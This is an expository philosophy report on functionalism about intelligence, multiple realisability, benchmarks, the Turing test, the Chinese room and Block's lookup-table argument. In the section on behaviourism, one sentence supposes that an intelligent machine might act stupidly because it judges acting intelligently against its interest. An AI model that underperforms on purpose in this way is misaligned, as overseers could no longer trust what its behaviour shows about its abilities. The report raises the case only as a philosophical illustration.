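# Functionalism about Intelligence and Multiple Realisability

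## Outputs, processes and realisation

Functionalism about intelligence is the view that a system is intelligent because of what it can do, or because of how its internal states work together, and not because of what it is made of. It applies an older idea about minds in general, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Functionalism* (2004) describes as the doctrine that a state counts as a thought, a desire or a pain because of its role in the surrounding system, whatever its internal constitution. Philosophers often pair functionalism with multiple realisability, the thesis that the same mental or functional property can have different kinds of underlying arrangement, perhaps neurons in one creature and silicon in another.

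Two short computer programs can introduce the vocabulary. Both sort numbers into ascending order, so given the list 4, 1, 3, 2, both print 1, 2, 3, 4. Insertion sort works roughly the way card players arrange a hand. It takes the numbers one at a time and slides each to the left past every larger number, stopping when it meets a smaller one. On this list it slides the 1 past the 4, then the 3 past the 4, then the 2 past the 4 and the 3, which takes six comparisons. Merge sort cuts the list in half, sorts each half, and then combines the halves by repeatedly taking the smaller of their two front numbers. It makes the pairs 1, 4 and 2, 3 and merges them, using five comparisons in all.

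An *output profile* is the set of outputs that a system gives, or would give, across a stated range of inputs. The definition includes outputs a system would give because nobody will ever run either program on every list of numbers, yet there is a fact about what each would print. A *process* is the sequence of internal steps by which a system gets from input to output, and the two programs use different processes. The *substrate* is the physical material in which a process runs. *Realisation* is the relation between a function or capacity and the particular physical or computational arrangement that carries it out, called its *realiser*. Insertion sort and merge sort are both realisers of the capacity to sort, and merge sort has its own realisers, such as the transistors of a laptop or a librarian with a stack of index cards.

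### Marr's three levels

David Marr gave the standard account of how outputs, processes and realisation fit together. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his book on vision, Marr (1982) argued that fully understanding an information-processing device requires understanding it at three levels, which he explained using the example of a supermarket cash register.

The top level is the computational theory, an account of what the device computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The register adds rather than multiplies because of what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not change the total, splitting the goods into two piles and paying for each separately should not change it either, and returning an item should cancel its price. Marr held that these conditions define addition. Other operations also meet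 all four (the cube root of the sum of two cubes, for example), but the example still shows that one can reason about what a device should compute before asking how it works.

The middle level, representation and algorithm, covers the notation for inputs and outputs and the procedure for turning one into the other. Thirty-seven can be written as 37, as the binary numeral 100101 or as XXXVII. Arabic numerals make it easy to spot a power of ten, binary numerals a power of two, and Roman numerals make multiplication hard. Even with the notation fixed, the engineer can usually choose among several procedures, some faster and some more tolerant of small inaccuracies. Most registers add the rightmost digits first and carry.

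The lowest level is the hardware. A child who adds two numbers from right to left and carries may be following the same procedure as the cash register's wires and transistors. Marr's more exotic example is a machine that W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman built from Tinkertoys, a children's wooden construction set. It plays noughts and crosses by a standard procedure that cannot lose.

In this report's terms, the middle level is the process and the bottom level is the substrate. The top level is similar to the output profile but not quite the same, because a computational theory describes the function a device is supposed to compute and why, while an output profile contains whatever the device actually produces, including mistakes.

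Marr described the levels as only loosely coupled, so there is a wide choice at each level, but a choice at one level still affects the others. Nerve fibres grow individually and in three dimensions, so a brain can easily form many connections, and it has about ten thousand times as many connections as cells. Conventional circuits have wires laid out more or less in two dimensions, which favours procedures that go one step at a time. A substrate can therefore determine which processes are practical, even where it rules none out in principle.

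Marr's own research provides a less tidy example than the cash register. To see depth, a visual system has to match points in the left eye's image with points in the right eye's. Marr and Tomaso Poggio published one algorithm for this in 1976 and another in 1979, both based on the same computational theory. Perceptual experiments persuaded them that the brain uses something roughly like the later algorithm and not the 1976 one.

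### Three grains of "same outputs"

The claim that two systems have the same outputs can mean at least three things, each more demanding than the one before.

The least demanding requirement is that the systems give the same answers on a finite test. Suppose a version of insertion sort compares numbers as text, character by character, as a dictionary orders words. It sorts single digits correctly, but it puts 10 before 9 because the character 1 comes before the character 9. A tester who used only single digits would never distinguish it from a correct version, however many lists they tried. Pylyshyn, in *What is Cognitive Science?*, notes that testers can try only a finite subset of a program's inputs, and that mathematicians who want to show that a program always agrees with a given function have to prove it, which is hard.

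A stricter standard requires the same answers to every possible input. Insertion sort and merge sort meet it for lists of numbers, and a textbook proof covers lists of any length. The standard needs qualifying for physical machines because their memory is finite. Pylyshyn gives the example of a calculator whose last digit is sometimes off by one from the answer a person gets by hand. He traces the discrepancy to how the machine represents numbers and to the size of its storage registers. Two calculators with registers of different sizes could agree on every everyday sum but differ on long ones, which is why an output profile is defined over a stated range of inputs.

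The strictest standard adds timing and errors, and by this standard the sorting programs differ. When each is given 1,024 different numbers already in order, insertion sort makes 1,023 comparisons, because it finds each number in place at the first look, while merge sort makes 5,120. When the list is reversed, merge sort still makes 5,120 comparisons, but insertion sort makes 523,776. The order of the input greatly changes the number of comparisons insertion sort makes but, in these two cases, doesn't change the number merge sort makes. This pattern distinguishes the programs whatever the speed of the chip, since a faster laptop shortens every run.

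Two systems that give identical answers to every input also make identical mistakes in normal running, but their mistakes can differ when something goes wrong inside. As Marr observed, algorithms tend to fail in radically different ways when they are near their limits or lack critical information. For example, if a hardware fault reverses the result of comparing 4 with 1 in the earlier list 4, 1, 3, 2, insertion sort outputs 4, 1, 2, 3, while merge sort with the same fault outputs 2, 3, 4, 1.

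Researchers have measured this for larger lists. *Robustness versus Performance in Sorting and Tournament Algorithms* (Elmenreich, 2009) compares six sorting methods by their accuracy under noisy comparisons and the number of comparisons they make, and finds that merge sort gives good accuracy for a reasonable number of comparisons. In an informal test on a personal blog, Ajith ran eight methods a hundred times each on lists of 100 random numbers, with noise in every comparison, and merge sort came fourth. *Beyond efficiency* (Ackley, 2013) proposes that such differences arise because robustness needs redundancy and efficiency removes it. Ajith's ranking only partly supports this explanation, since bubble sort, which is slow, came third, but insertion sort, which is also slow on random lists, came last.

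People diverge from programs in the same way. *The difficulties of executing simple algorithms* (2013) reports that some educated adults classify 798 as an odd number, and that many say a triangle with three unequal sides is not a triangle. People make these mistakes even in untimed tasks, and even when they can state the full rule for the category. A program that checks the last digit classifies 798 correctly. The adult and the program agree on most numbers, so a short test might well show no difference between them.

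Cognitive scientists use two terms that partly overlap with these grains. Pylyshyn calls a theory *weakly equivalent* to a person if it accounts only for the input-output behaviour that experimenters observe in the laboratory, and *strongly equivalent* if it also gives the procedure by which the person produces that behaviour. Dawson (2022), in *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition*, takes strong equivalence to require the same input-output mapping, the same algorithm and the same architecture (the basic built-in operations). Weak equivalence thus does not clearly distinguish passing a finite test from agreeing on every input. Strong equivalence goes beyond all three grains because it concerns the process itself. Timing and errors are evidence about a process, but a programmer could always add delays and faults to one program to make it imitate another.

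### Many substrates and many processes

Writers on multiple realisability often conflate the claim that a single process can run in many substrates with the claim that many processes can produce a single output profile. The two are easy to confuse because "realiser" is used in both cases. Wood and silicon can both realise the procedure for noughts and crosses, and insertion sort and merge sort can both realise the capacity to sort.

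Early functionalists drew the many-substrates claim from computing. They described a mind by a machine table, a list of instructions that specifies the next state and the output for each combination of current state and input. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the states in such a table are not tied to any particular physical make-up, since the same program can run on different sorts of hardware. But two machines with the same table also follow the same steps, so the argument covers differences in material and not differences in process.

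The claim that one process can run in many substrates implies nothing about whether different processes could produce the same outputs. If there were exactly one procedure for sorting numbers, it could still run in silicon, in wood and in a clerk's hands, so the many-substrates claim would be true of sorting and the many-processes claim false. Nor does the many-processes claim depend on the many-substrates claim. Insertion sort and merge sort would be different processes with the same outputs even if silicon were the only material that could compute anything.

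The many-processes claim needs its own support, which is easy to provide for its barest form. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* argues that if any algorithm produces a given set of outputs from a given set of inputs, then indefinitely many do. This is right, but many of the extra algorithms differ only trivially. Suppose a machine reads a string of ones and zeros and reports after each symbol whether the number of ones so far is even. It needs only two internal states. A four-state machine that counts the ones in a cycle of four and reports "even" at two of the positions has a different machine table but always gives the same reports. We could add redundant states without limit, but nobody would consider the results interestingly different ways of telling odd from even.

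Limits on time and memory rule out some algorithms that would produce the required outputs. Four different numbers can be arranged in 24 orders. Four yes-or-no comparisons can distinguish at most 16 cases and five can distinguish 32, so a procedure that relies on comparisons alone needs at least five to guarantee sorting four numbers. Merge sort never needs more than five, but insertion sort sometimes needs six. A limit of five would therefore exclude insertion sort without changing the required outputs. For a capacity as demanding as general intelligence, an argument that ignores such limits shows that alternatives to any given algorithm exist in principle, but not how many of them differ in interesting ways and could finish in a reasonable time on a machine that could be built.

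### Why this matters for AGI and its tests

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an artificial system that has general intelligence, meaning sufficiently broad and deep competence across many cognitive domains. Authors disagree about what else general intelligence requires. Developers and researchers commonly measure progress towards AGI with behavioural benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored only on a system's outputs.

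A benchmark is therefore a finite test, and two gaps separate its score from a conclusion about how a system works. The first is between the score and the system's output profile. The program that compares numbers as text gets a perfect score on single digits, but that score does not establish its output profile on longer numbers. More test items, better chosen, can narrow this gap. The second gap, which the many-processes claim concerns, is between the output profile and the process that produces it. More items of the same sort do not obviously narrow this one, because two processes could agree on every item anyone might add.

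ELIZA, a conversation program that Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966, illustrates both gaps. Dawson recounts that it cut the user's sentences into templates and built replies from the pieces. Weizenbaum had not meant it as a model of understanding, but some users were very hard to convince that it was not human. A large neural network would be harder to judge, because nobody wrote its internal procedure by hand. Seol (2026), an independent researcher, writes in the preprint *The Giant Hippocampus* that the benchmark performance of the language model GPT-3 does not explain which internal mechanisms produce which capability. This point follows from the many-processes claim alone and does not depend on the preprint's larger theory about brains and network design.

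Both sides in the argument over AGI can use the claim that different processes can produce the same outputs. If intelligence consists in having the right outputs, a machine can be intelligent without working as a person does, and benchmarks can test for intelligence without examining the machine's internal workings. If it depends on the right kind of process, however, the claim gives a reason to distrust high benchmark scores, since the wrong kind of process could produce them.

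## Functionalism about intelligence

Functionalists agree that intelligence does not depend on what a system is made of, but they disagree about how much it depends on the system's internal states. Some define intelligence only by what a system would do. Others also require its internal states to affect one another in a certain pattern, so a machine could count as intelligent under one definition but not another.

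### From dispositions to causal roles

Functionalism grew partly out of logical behaviourism, the view that every statement about a mind means the same as some statement about behavioural dispositions. A disposition is a fact about what something would do in given circumstances. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "Amelia is thirsty" means roughly that if someone offers Amelia water, she will be disposed to drink it, other things being equal. In 1949, Gilbert Ryle insisted that a disposition is not an inner cause. Glass is brittle in that it breaks easily, and brittleness is not a further thing inside the glass that makes it break.

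One difficulty for behaviourism is that a mental state seldom leads to any particular behaviour by itself. Ned Block illustrates this in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) with the desire for an ice cream cone, and credits the point to Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach. A man who wants a cone will take the one in front of him only if he knows what it is and does not suspect that it is a tube of axle grease. Even then, he may refuse it if he has a stronger desire to avoid owing a favour. Block and Fodor argued more generally in 1972 that what an organism is disposed to do depends on its beliefs and desires together, along with its memories and current sensory inputs. A behaviourist who tries to define the desire for a cone therefore has to mention other mental states, which behaviourists had hoped to avoid.

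Hilary Putnam's machine functionalism, from the 1960s, takes those other states into account by identifying each mental state with a state in a machine table, a list of instructions that early functionalists borrowed from computing. In the version Putnam preferred, the table gives only the probability of each next state and output. On this view, believing that it will rain is a disposition to take an umbrella after looking at the forecast if one also wants to stay dry.

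Block, in *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, gives a table small enough to write out in full:

| Current state | Output on receiving a 1 | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| S₁ | 1 | S₂ |
| S₂ | 2 | S₃ |
| S₃ | 3 | S₁ |

When the machine receives nothing, it outputs nothing and stays in the same state. It counts ones in cycles of three and tracks the count only by changing state, because it has no separate memory.

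David Lewis worked out a way to define states like these without naming them, building on a technique of Frank Ramsey's. Applied to the counter, it gives this definition: the machine is in S₁ if and only if there are states x, y and z such that

- in x, a 1 produces the output 1 and moves the machine to y;
- in y, a 1 produces the output 2 and moves the machine to z;
- in z, a 1 produces the output 3 and moves the machine to x;
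- in all of them, no input produces no output and no change of state;
- the machine is now in x.

The definition specifies inputs, outputs and the causal relations among states, but no material, so x could be the position of a cogwheel or a pattern of electric charge. However, x is S₁ only if it has the right causal relations to y and z, so a state that produced the output 1 and then led to no other state would not be S₁.

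Lewis did the same with generalisations about minds. In the Encyclopedia's simplified example, pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to make a person feel anxious, wince or moan, believe that the body is damaged, and want the state to end. Replacing every mental term with a variable defines the pain, the belief and the desire together. This suits people better than a machine table does, because a person has many beliefs and desires at once, whereas each state in a table is a total state of the machine.

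Lewis and David Armstrong took their generalisations from common sense, while other functionalists, such as Jerry Fodor, take them from scientific psychology. The choice affects which systems qualify. The roles drawn from common sense are so loose that, as Block objected, the economy of Bolivia might fill them. Those drawn from psychology may be so detailed that they exclude creatures whose states only roughly match the pattern of ours.

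Philosophers also disagree about how much internal organisation Lewis and Armstrong required. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, classes both as input-output functionalists, who hold that a brain's internal wiring does not matter as long as its outputs to the body depend in the right way on its inputs from the senses. Mainstream functionalists, as he calls them, also require the right organisation throughout the brain. Suppose a robot's artificial brain converts sensory input into motor output exactly as a human brain would, but with different algorithms. Input-output functionalists would say that the robot has a human mind, while mainstream functionalists would deny, or at least doubt, that it has a mind at all.

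Pelczar himself defends an input-output view of cognition. But a definition like Lewis's does seem to constrain a system's internal states, since a state must produce a belief and a desire, not only a wince, to count as pain. Block points out in *Troubles with Functionalism* that, because of such constraints, some possible organisms have mental states according to behaviourism but not according to functionalism. Causal-role functionalism, as this report uses the term, includes these constraints.

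### Intelligence as a second-order property

Intelligence is not obviously a state that comes and goes, as pain and thirst are. Block uses the word to mean having thought or reason, not being cleverer than someone else. He suggests that intelligence is plausibly a second-order mental property. On this view, a system has intelligence by having first-order states, such as beliefs and desires, that change in certain ways in response to one another and to sensory inputs.

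Suppose a woman wants milk and believes the corner shop is open. She sees a "closed" sign, drops the belief, remembers a garage that sells milk and decides to walk there. Her intelligence lies in how the sign changed her belief and how the new belief combined with her desire to change her plan, not in a further belief or desire.

This suggestion fits causal-role functionalism well because it requires first-order states that have causes and effects. A machine functionalist could also accept it, though intelligence would then be a pattern in how the states of a machine table lead to one another, not a single state. Ryle could not easily accept it because, as Block notes, pure dispositions have no causal role in any straightforward sense.

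The suggestion also makes one dispute among functionalists less pressing. Role functionalists identify pain with the property of having some state that plays the pain role. Realiser functionalists, such as Lewis and Armstrong in their early work, identify it with whichever physical state plays the role, so human pain and Martian pain could be different states. But both camps can agree that an intelligent human and an intelligent Martian share the property of having states that interact in the right way.

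A behaviourist can instead leave out the first-order states and define intelligence directly by outputs. In the strongest version Block can construct, conversational intelligence is the disposition to respond sensibly to any sequence of verbal stimuli, including questions that nobody asks. He doubts that anyone could define "sensible" without presupposing intelligence, but grants for the sake of argument that it can be done.

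Behaviourism about intelligence is harder to refute than behaviourism about pain. Putnam imagined "super-super-spartans", who feel pain but have no disposition to show it, and one can equally imagine perfect actors who show pain but feel none. Similarly, an intelligent machine might act stupidly because it believes that acting intelligently is against its interest, so intelligence does not require a disposition to act intelligently. But there is no obvious equivalent of the actors, because a system that could pretend perfectly to be intelligent, whatever anyone said to it, would seemingly have to be intelligent.

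Block then shows how a behaviourist could deal with the spartans too, by replacing the disposition with a capacity. A paralysed person, or one with a reason to play dumb, still has the capacity to respond sensibly. The drawback is that specifying a capacity means mentioning internal states, such as suitable motives and working input and output organs. The capacity version is the strongest form of the behavioural view, and Block argues against it with the example of a machine that takes every reply from a lookup table.

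### What Turing proposed in 1950

Alan Turing proposed a test to replace the question of whether machines can think. A judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person in separate rooms, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Commentators disagree about whether Turing was offering a definition of intelligence.

Block first presents the Turing test as a definition, on which a thing is intelligent if and only if it can pass. He then explains that Turing kept only the claim that passing is sufficient for intelligence. Turing conceded that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does, so an intelligent machine might fail. He replied that if a machine can nevertheless play the game satisfactorily, "we need not be troubled by this objection".

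The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the same paper as an early form of functionalism, in which Turing identifies thoughts with states defined by their roles in producing further internal states and verbal outputs. On this reading, what a thought is depends partly on what happens between question and answer. The remark that Block quotes supports the claim that passing is sufficient, but it leaves open whether Turing believed that thinking consists in passing or only that passing would be a good enough reason to attribute thought to a machine.

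A human judge makes the test unreliable on any of these readings. An expert might recognise an intelligent machine as a machine by its style, and a stupid machine might fool a naive judge. At a 1991 contest in the Boston Computer Museum, five of ten judges classified a variant of ELIZA as human. The program's topic was "whimsical conversation", and Block, one of the referees, admits they did not enforce the rule against trick questions.

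The result counts against treating a judge's verdict as sufficient for intelligence, but it does not refute the behavioural view. The program produced nonsense when a judge typed a remark ending in "aren't you?", so it lacked the capacity to respond sensibly to everything a person might type.

### Behaviour as a working criterion

One can also use behaviour to identify intelligent systems without claiming that intelligence consists in behaviour. In *Intelligent Behaviour*, Coelho Mollo offers what he calls an operational characterisation for use across psychology, the study of animal behaviour and AI research. It does not state necessary and sufficient conditions.

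Coelho Mollo wants a characterisation of intelligence that favours no species, no origin (natural or artificial) and no kind of mechanism. It should also help explain things that the notions of cognition and rationality do not already explain, and stay reasonably close to how scientists use the word. The requirement about mechanisms covers internal organisation as well as material. He thinks it likely that different organisations can give rise to intelligence, although he would give this up if research showed that only one could.

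The characterisation draws on features that recur in existing definitions. An intelligent system is one whose behaviour is, often enough,

- *general*, meaning appropriate across a variety of circumstances;
- *flexible*, meaning that it changes appropriately when circumstances are new, altered or uncertain;
- *goal-directed*, meaning appropriate to goals that the system plausibly has;
- *adaptive*, meaning that it changes appropriately in response to the system's past dealings with the world.

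"Often enough" rules out flukes. A system that only recognises objects in pictures is not general enough to count as intelligent. Generality and flexibility come in degrees, and Coelho Mollo prefers a vague threshold to the more liberal view that nearly all organisms have at least a little intelligence. He argues that if researchers already describe bacteria as cognitive, also calling them slightly intelligent adds little. He leaves open whether any bacterium or plant meets the threshold. The programs Deep Blue and AlphaGo might count as rational within chess and Go without being intelligent.

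Coelho Mollo can tolerate exceptions because he offers symptoms of intelligence, not a definition. He regards Block's lookup-table machine as a contrived case that the laws of nature rule out, and he sees no reason why failing on it should make the characterisation less useful for real systems. This is reasonable for a working criterion, but it means that people who disagree about whether a machine with all four features is really intelligent cannot use the criterion to settle the question.

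Applying the criterion also takes judgement. Someone has to decide which goals a system plausibly has and which responses are appropriate to them, and this poses the same problem that Block raised about "sensible". The fourth feature is hard to apply to a chatbot that adapts within a conversation but keeps nothing for the next one, because the characterisation does not specify which period counts.

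Once researchers have identified an intelligent system by its behaviour, they can ask what produces that behaviour. Many cognitive scientists think it comes from computation over internal representations, which are states that stand in for things in the environment. Coelho Mollo thinks this explains only part of intelligence. Very general and flexible behaviour may need representations that a system can store, reuse and recombine, somewhat as speakers recombine words, but navigation may need only something like a map. People also rely on real maps, language and landmarks. His account therefore allows different processes to underlie intelligent behaviour, though it does not establish how many do.

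### Agüera y Arcas on imitation

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, makes the stronger claim that intelligence itself is functional. MIT's Poggio Lab describes his 2025 book *What Is Intelligence?* as arguing that intelligence is substrate-independent. Closer to Truth's *Agüera y Arcas's Computational Functionalism* quotes his definition of intelligence as "the ability to model, predict, and influence one's future".

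Agüera y Arcas begins an essay on the book with a result that Turing published in 1936. A universal machine, given a coded description of any other computing machine, will compute the same sequence as that machine. Engineers could in principle build the universal machine from gears, silicon chips or even a billiard table. A machine that imitates a computation also performs it. Agüera y Arcas argues that if intelligence is likewise a function, then a machine that imitates intelligence is intelligent.

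He finds functions throughout biology too. Kidneys filter urea from the blood, and an artificial ear works to the extent that it converts sound into stimulation of the auditory nerve. Cells make ATP, the molecule that carries energy around the body, by one pathway that uses oxygen and another that does not. The second takes over during very hard exercise, and the rest of the body can use the ATP whichever pathway made it.

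These examples support two different claims. The universal machine follows the other machine's instructions, so it illustrates one process running in many substrates. The ATP pathways are different processes with the same product. Agüera y Arcas adds the condition that toxic by-products must not build up, so the pathways are interchangeable only within limits. Two ways of producing intelligent answers could likewise be interchangeable for some purposes but not others.

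None of this establishes that intelligence is a function. John Searle objected that a computer simulation of a storm leaves nobody wet, and asked why anyone would expect a simulation of mental processes to have mental processes. Agüera y Arcas groups this with objections that appeal to life and to souls, and replies that all of them imply something mysterious at the core of subjective experience. This reply describes what the objections imply more than it rebuts them. A functionalist can answer more directly that a simulated calculation is a calculation, even though a simulated storm is not wet. The question is then whether intelligence is more like a storm or a calculation.

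### The Chinese room

In his best-known argument, published in 1980, Searle tries to show that understanding is not like calculation. He imagines that cognitive scientists have discovered the program that a Chinese speaker's mind runs. A person who understands only English sits in a room with a library that contains this program, written in English. Slips of paper with Chinese characters arrive under a door.

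In Block's description, a blackboard shows a state number, say 17, so the person takes down book 17, looks up the incoming characters and checks what is on a scratch pad. The book specifies what to change on the pad, which characters to write on the outgoing slip, and the new number to put on the board, 193. Chinese speakers outside find the replies sensible. The program describes the symbol processing of a real speaker, so the room has internal states that affect one another and is not just a store of ready-made answers. It therefore tests causal-role functionalism as well as the behavioural view.

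The argument has these steps:

1. The person in the room carries out the same program as a Chinese speaker.
2. The person does not understand Chinese.
3. If the person does not understand Chinese, nothing in the room does.
4. Carrying out the program is therefore not sufficient for understanding Chinese.
5. The same reasoning applies to any program and any kind of understanding, so symbol processing is never what makes something understand.

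The *systems reply* rejects step 3. Block compares the step to arguing that because Bill has never sold uranium to North Korea, Bill's company has never done so. The person in the room does the job of a computer's central processor, and nobody should expect a processor to understand what the whole computer understands. Defenders of the reply add that the whole system, including the person, the program, the board and the paper, does understand Chinese.

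Searle answered with a version in which the person memorises the library, keeps the scratch pad and the state number in mind, and converses in spoken Chinese outside the room. He argued that the system now consists only of the person, who still understands no Chinese. Block replied that the other components are still there. When the program calls for copying from one register to another, the person has to copy from one mental scratch pad to another.

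Block thinks two systems now share one body. He imagines that the person runs the simulation as a nine-to-five job. If somebody speaks English to the person during working hours, the reply is a request in Chinese to speak Chinese. If the Chinese system decides to become a magician, it must suspend its plans at five o'clock. The English speaker is unaware of the Chinese system's thoughts, but this does not show that the Chinese system has none, just as one personality in a case of multiple personality can be unaware of another.

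According to the *robot reply*, the symbols in the room may mean nothing, but only because they aren't connected to the world. If the computer were inside a robot with cameras and limbs, its symbol for "cat" could depend on cats. Searle answered that anyone who argues this already concedes that symbol processing is not enough for understanding. He also imagined the person inside the robot, where some incoming symbols come from a camera and some outgoing ones drive motors. The person knows none of this and still understands nothing.

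Functionalists can accept the concession, because the roles they describe can include perception and action. Block notes that people say "two cats" when faced with a pair of cats and not when faced with five, and that a functionalist can count this as part of what gives "two" its meaning. In his other answer, Searle relies on step 3 again, since he looks for understanding in the person and not in the robot.

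The Chinese room therefore does not refute functionalism unless there is an independent reason to accept step 3. Searle also holds that thoughts can be about things only if they belong to a conscious system. This might be such a reason, since Block doubts that the Chinese system would be conscious. But the systems reply does not prove that the system understands. Block allows that people will accept the reply only to the extent that they find the symbol-processing theory of mind plausible on empirical grounds.

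Getting from understanding to intelligence takes a further step. Block separates intelligence from intentionality, the property thoughts have of being about things. He holds that intelligence depends on what a system can do, while intentionality depends partly on its history. He imagines particles in a swamp coming together by chance to form an exact duplicate of your brain. Connected to suitable inputs and outputs, the duplicate could solve an arithmetic problem, so it is arguably intelligent. But it cannot think that Bernini vandalised the Pantheon, because it has never had any contact with either.

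If he is right, the Chinese room could be intelligent even if Searle is right that it understands nothing. But this is hard to reconcile with Block's earlier suggestion that intelligence is a second-order property, because a system with no thoughts about anything would have no beliefs or desires to change. Functionalists who define intelligence through beliefs and desires therefore need an answer to Searle, though those who define it as a capacity to solve problems may not need one.

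### Feser's objection

The philosopher Edward Feser objects to functional definitions on different grounds. In a 2026 comment in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues defined general intelligence by the breadth and depth of a system's cognitive abilities. Feser (2026) replies in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* that this definition is circular if "cognitive" means "requiring intelligence", and that it is too broad because it does not distinguish real intelligence from mimicry.

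Feser's third complaint applies to functional definitions more widely. Water is clear and liquid at room temperature, but these features follow from what water is and do not make it water. Heavy water has them too. He argues that abilities in mathematics, language and science likewise follow from intelligence but are not its essence, which is why immaturity or brain damage can prevent them from appearing. He takes the essence of intelligence to be a set of connected capacities to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions, and draw logical conclusions from those propositions.

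The best functionalist reply first questions the comparison with water. Block distinguishes structural kinds, such as water, which have a hidden composition, from functional kinds, such as mousetraps and genes, which do not. A piece of DNA is a gene because of its function in relation to the mechanisms that read it, and Martian genes might not contain DNA.

In *Is There Anything “Artificial” About Artificial Intelligence?*, Agüera y Arcas tells Crockett that his functional definition of life concerns what life does as opposed to its essence. He concedes more than he needs to, because the essence of a functional kind is its function. Researchers may still have to discover what that function is, as Mendelian geneticists did when they studied what genes do without describing their molecules.

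A causal-role functionalist can also accept most of Feser's account. It consists of capacities, which a functionalist would describe as states that combine and cause one another in logical patterns, and this is close to Block's second-order property. The possibility of interference does not distinguish these capacities from the abilities that Feser treats as effects, because circumstances can also prevent people from reasoning logically, as a reader commented under his post. Feser's complaint is stronger against a bare list of tasks, which does not explain why those tasks belong together.

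Feser would reply that a machine only simulates concepts. In his view, AI algorithms respond to the physical properties of symbols and never to their meanings, so more data only makes the simulation more convincing. He compares AI to stage magic, which could never become real magic, however good it got, because sleight of hand is the wrong kind of method. But the definition of magic excludes effects produced by sleight of hand. Functionalists and their critics disagree about whether the definition of intelligence similarly excludes some methods.

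The argument about meaning may also rule out understanding in brains. On the computational picture that Block describes, the brain's simplest processors respond only to the form of their signals, yet together they control processes that make sense as decisions and solutions to problems. If parts that respond only to form could never make up a whole that understands meaning, then brains on this picture could not understand anything either. Someone who believes that the intellect is not material can accept that conclusion, but anyone else who uses the argument against machines has to explain what brains have that machines lack.

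## The lookup table and the claim that process matters

Behaviourists and causal-role functionalists agree that a system's material does not matter to its intelligence. Behaviourists also hold that the process does not matter, as long as it yields the right outputs. In his 1981 paper, Block argues against this further claim and defends psychologism, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal information processing that produces it. If he is right, two systems could have the same actual and potential behaviour, yet one could be fully intelligent and the other not intelligent at all.

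### Intelligent Martians

Psychologism allows that a machine could be intelligent without thinking as people do. Block illustrates this with an example near the start of the paper. Suppose humans meet Martians who behave just as humans do. The two peoples trade, learn each other's languages, write for each other's journals and enjoy each other's films. Then their psychologists compare their findings and discover that Martian minds work very differently from human ones.

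Block describes the difference as a series of engineering choices. An engineer who wants a machine to draw inferences from English sentences could store the sentences in English and write rules of inference that apply to English. Or the machine could first translate each sentence into an artificial language that makes its logical form obvious. The rules would then be simpler, but the machine would have to translate. If humans and Martians differ in many such ways, it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude that Martians are not intelligent.

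Block accepts that many different processes can produce intelligent behaviour, but he denies that every process with the right outputs is intelligent. A single counterexample is enough to show this, so he does not have to identify anything that all intelligent processes share.

### The definition under attack

Block wants to refute the best behaviourist definition he can find, so he first repairs the one that people usually draw from Turing. The crudest version defines intelligence as passing the Turing test whenever somebody gives it. This makes the test infallible by stipulation, so nobody could sensibly ask whether an intelligent machine had failed because of a fault or a stupid one had passed by luck. Defining intelligence as a disposition to pass allows for both possibilities. Block also replaces the judge's verdict with the requirement that the responses be sensible, and then replaces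 the disposition with a capacity, as the previous section explained.

He explains the change from disposition to capacity with two kinds of conditional statement. To a first approximation, a disposition consists of facts of the form "if input *i* occurs, the system gives output *o*". A capacity consists of facts of the form "if the system is in internal state *s* and input *i* occurs, it gives output *o*". For a paralysed person, *s* would include working muscles, and for a machine it might only include intact fuses. A behaviourist can describe these states in physical terms, without mentioning beliefs or desires. The repaired definition says that intelligence, or at least conversational intelligence, is the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of verbal stimuli.

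The objections to behaviourism described earlier do not refute this definition. Paralysed people still meet it, and no combination of mental states without intelligence seems able to produce sensible replies to everything. Block therefore needs a new kind of counterexample to the claim that the capacity is *sufficient* for intelligence.

### A machine that stores every conversation

A person can type only so many sentences in an hour, and English has a finite number of words, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is finite. Block imagines a large team of programmers listing every such conversation in which at least one party's contributions are sensible. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might write down what Block's fictional Aunt Bertha would say.

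The machine holds this list on tape. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and types its fourth, and so on. In a smaller version, the programmers arrange the conversations as a tree and store only one reply to each remark. If the judge types that the room is cold, the stored reply might be that Aunt Bertha has brought a cardigan, followed by a branch for everything the judge could type next.

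Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had sketched a similar machine in 1956, but Block worked out the argument in detail. We can set it out as follows:

1. If the behavioural view is true, then anything that has the capacity to respond sensibly to every possible sequence of remarks is intelligent, simply because of what intelligence is.
2. A machine that stores sensible replies for every possible conversation of a given length is logically possible.
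3. This machine would have the capacity to respond sensibly in any conversation of that length.
4. The machine would not be intelligent.
5. The capacity is therefore not sufficient for intelligence, and the behavioural view is false.
6. An intelligent person could have the same capacity, so the difference between the person and the machine must lie in how they produce their replies.

Block admits a small gap before the last step, because he has shown only that the machine's replies are sensible, not that they match a real person's. He suggests the programmers could close this gap by using a psychological theory of Aunt Bertha to work out exactly what she would say.

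The argument extends beyond conversation. Martians might have eyes that send their brains a series of pictures made of black and white dots, like old newspaper photographs. This would be no reason to call them unintelligent. But there are only finitely many sequences of dot pictures of a given length, so programmers could in principle list these too, along with similar inputs from the other senses, and store a suitable movement for each. The resulting robot would behave as intelligently as a person in every situation but get all its behaviour from a table.

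### Whether the machine's behaviour is good enough

Hanoch Ben-Yami accepts that the machine lacks intelligence, but in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005) he argues that this is because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. He concludes that the example supports a version of behaviourism. He sides with Wittgenstein, who thought that, as far as psychology is concerned, the inside of the head could be chaos.

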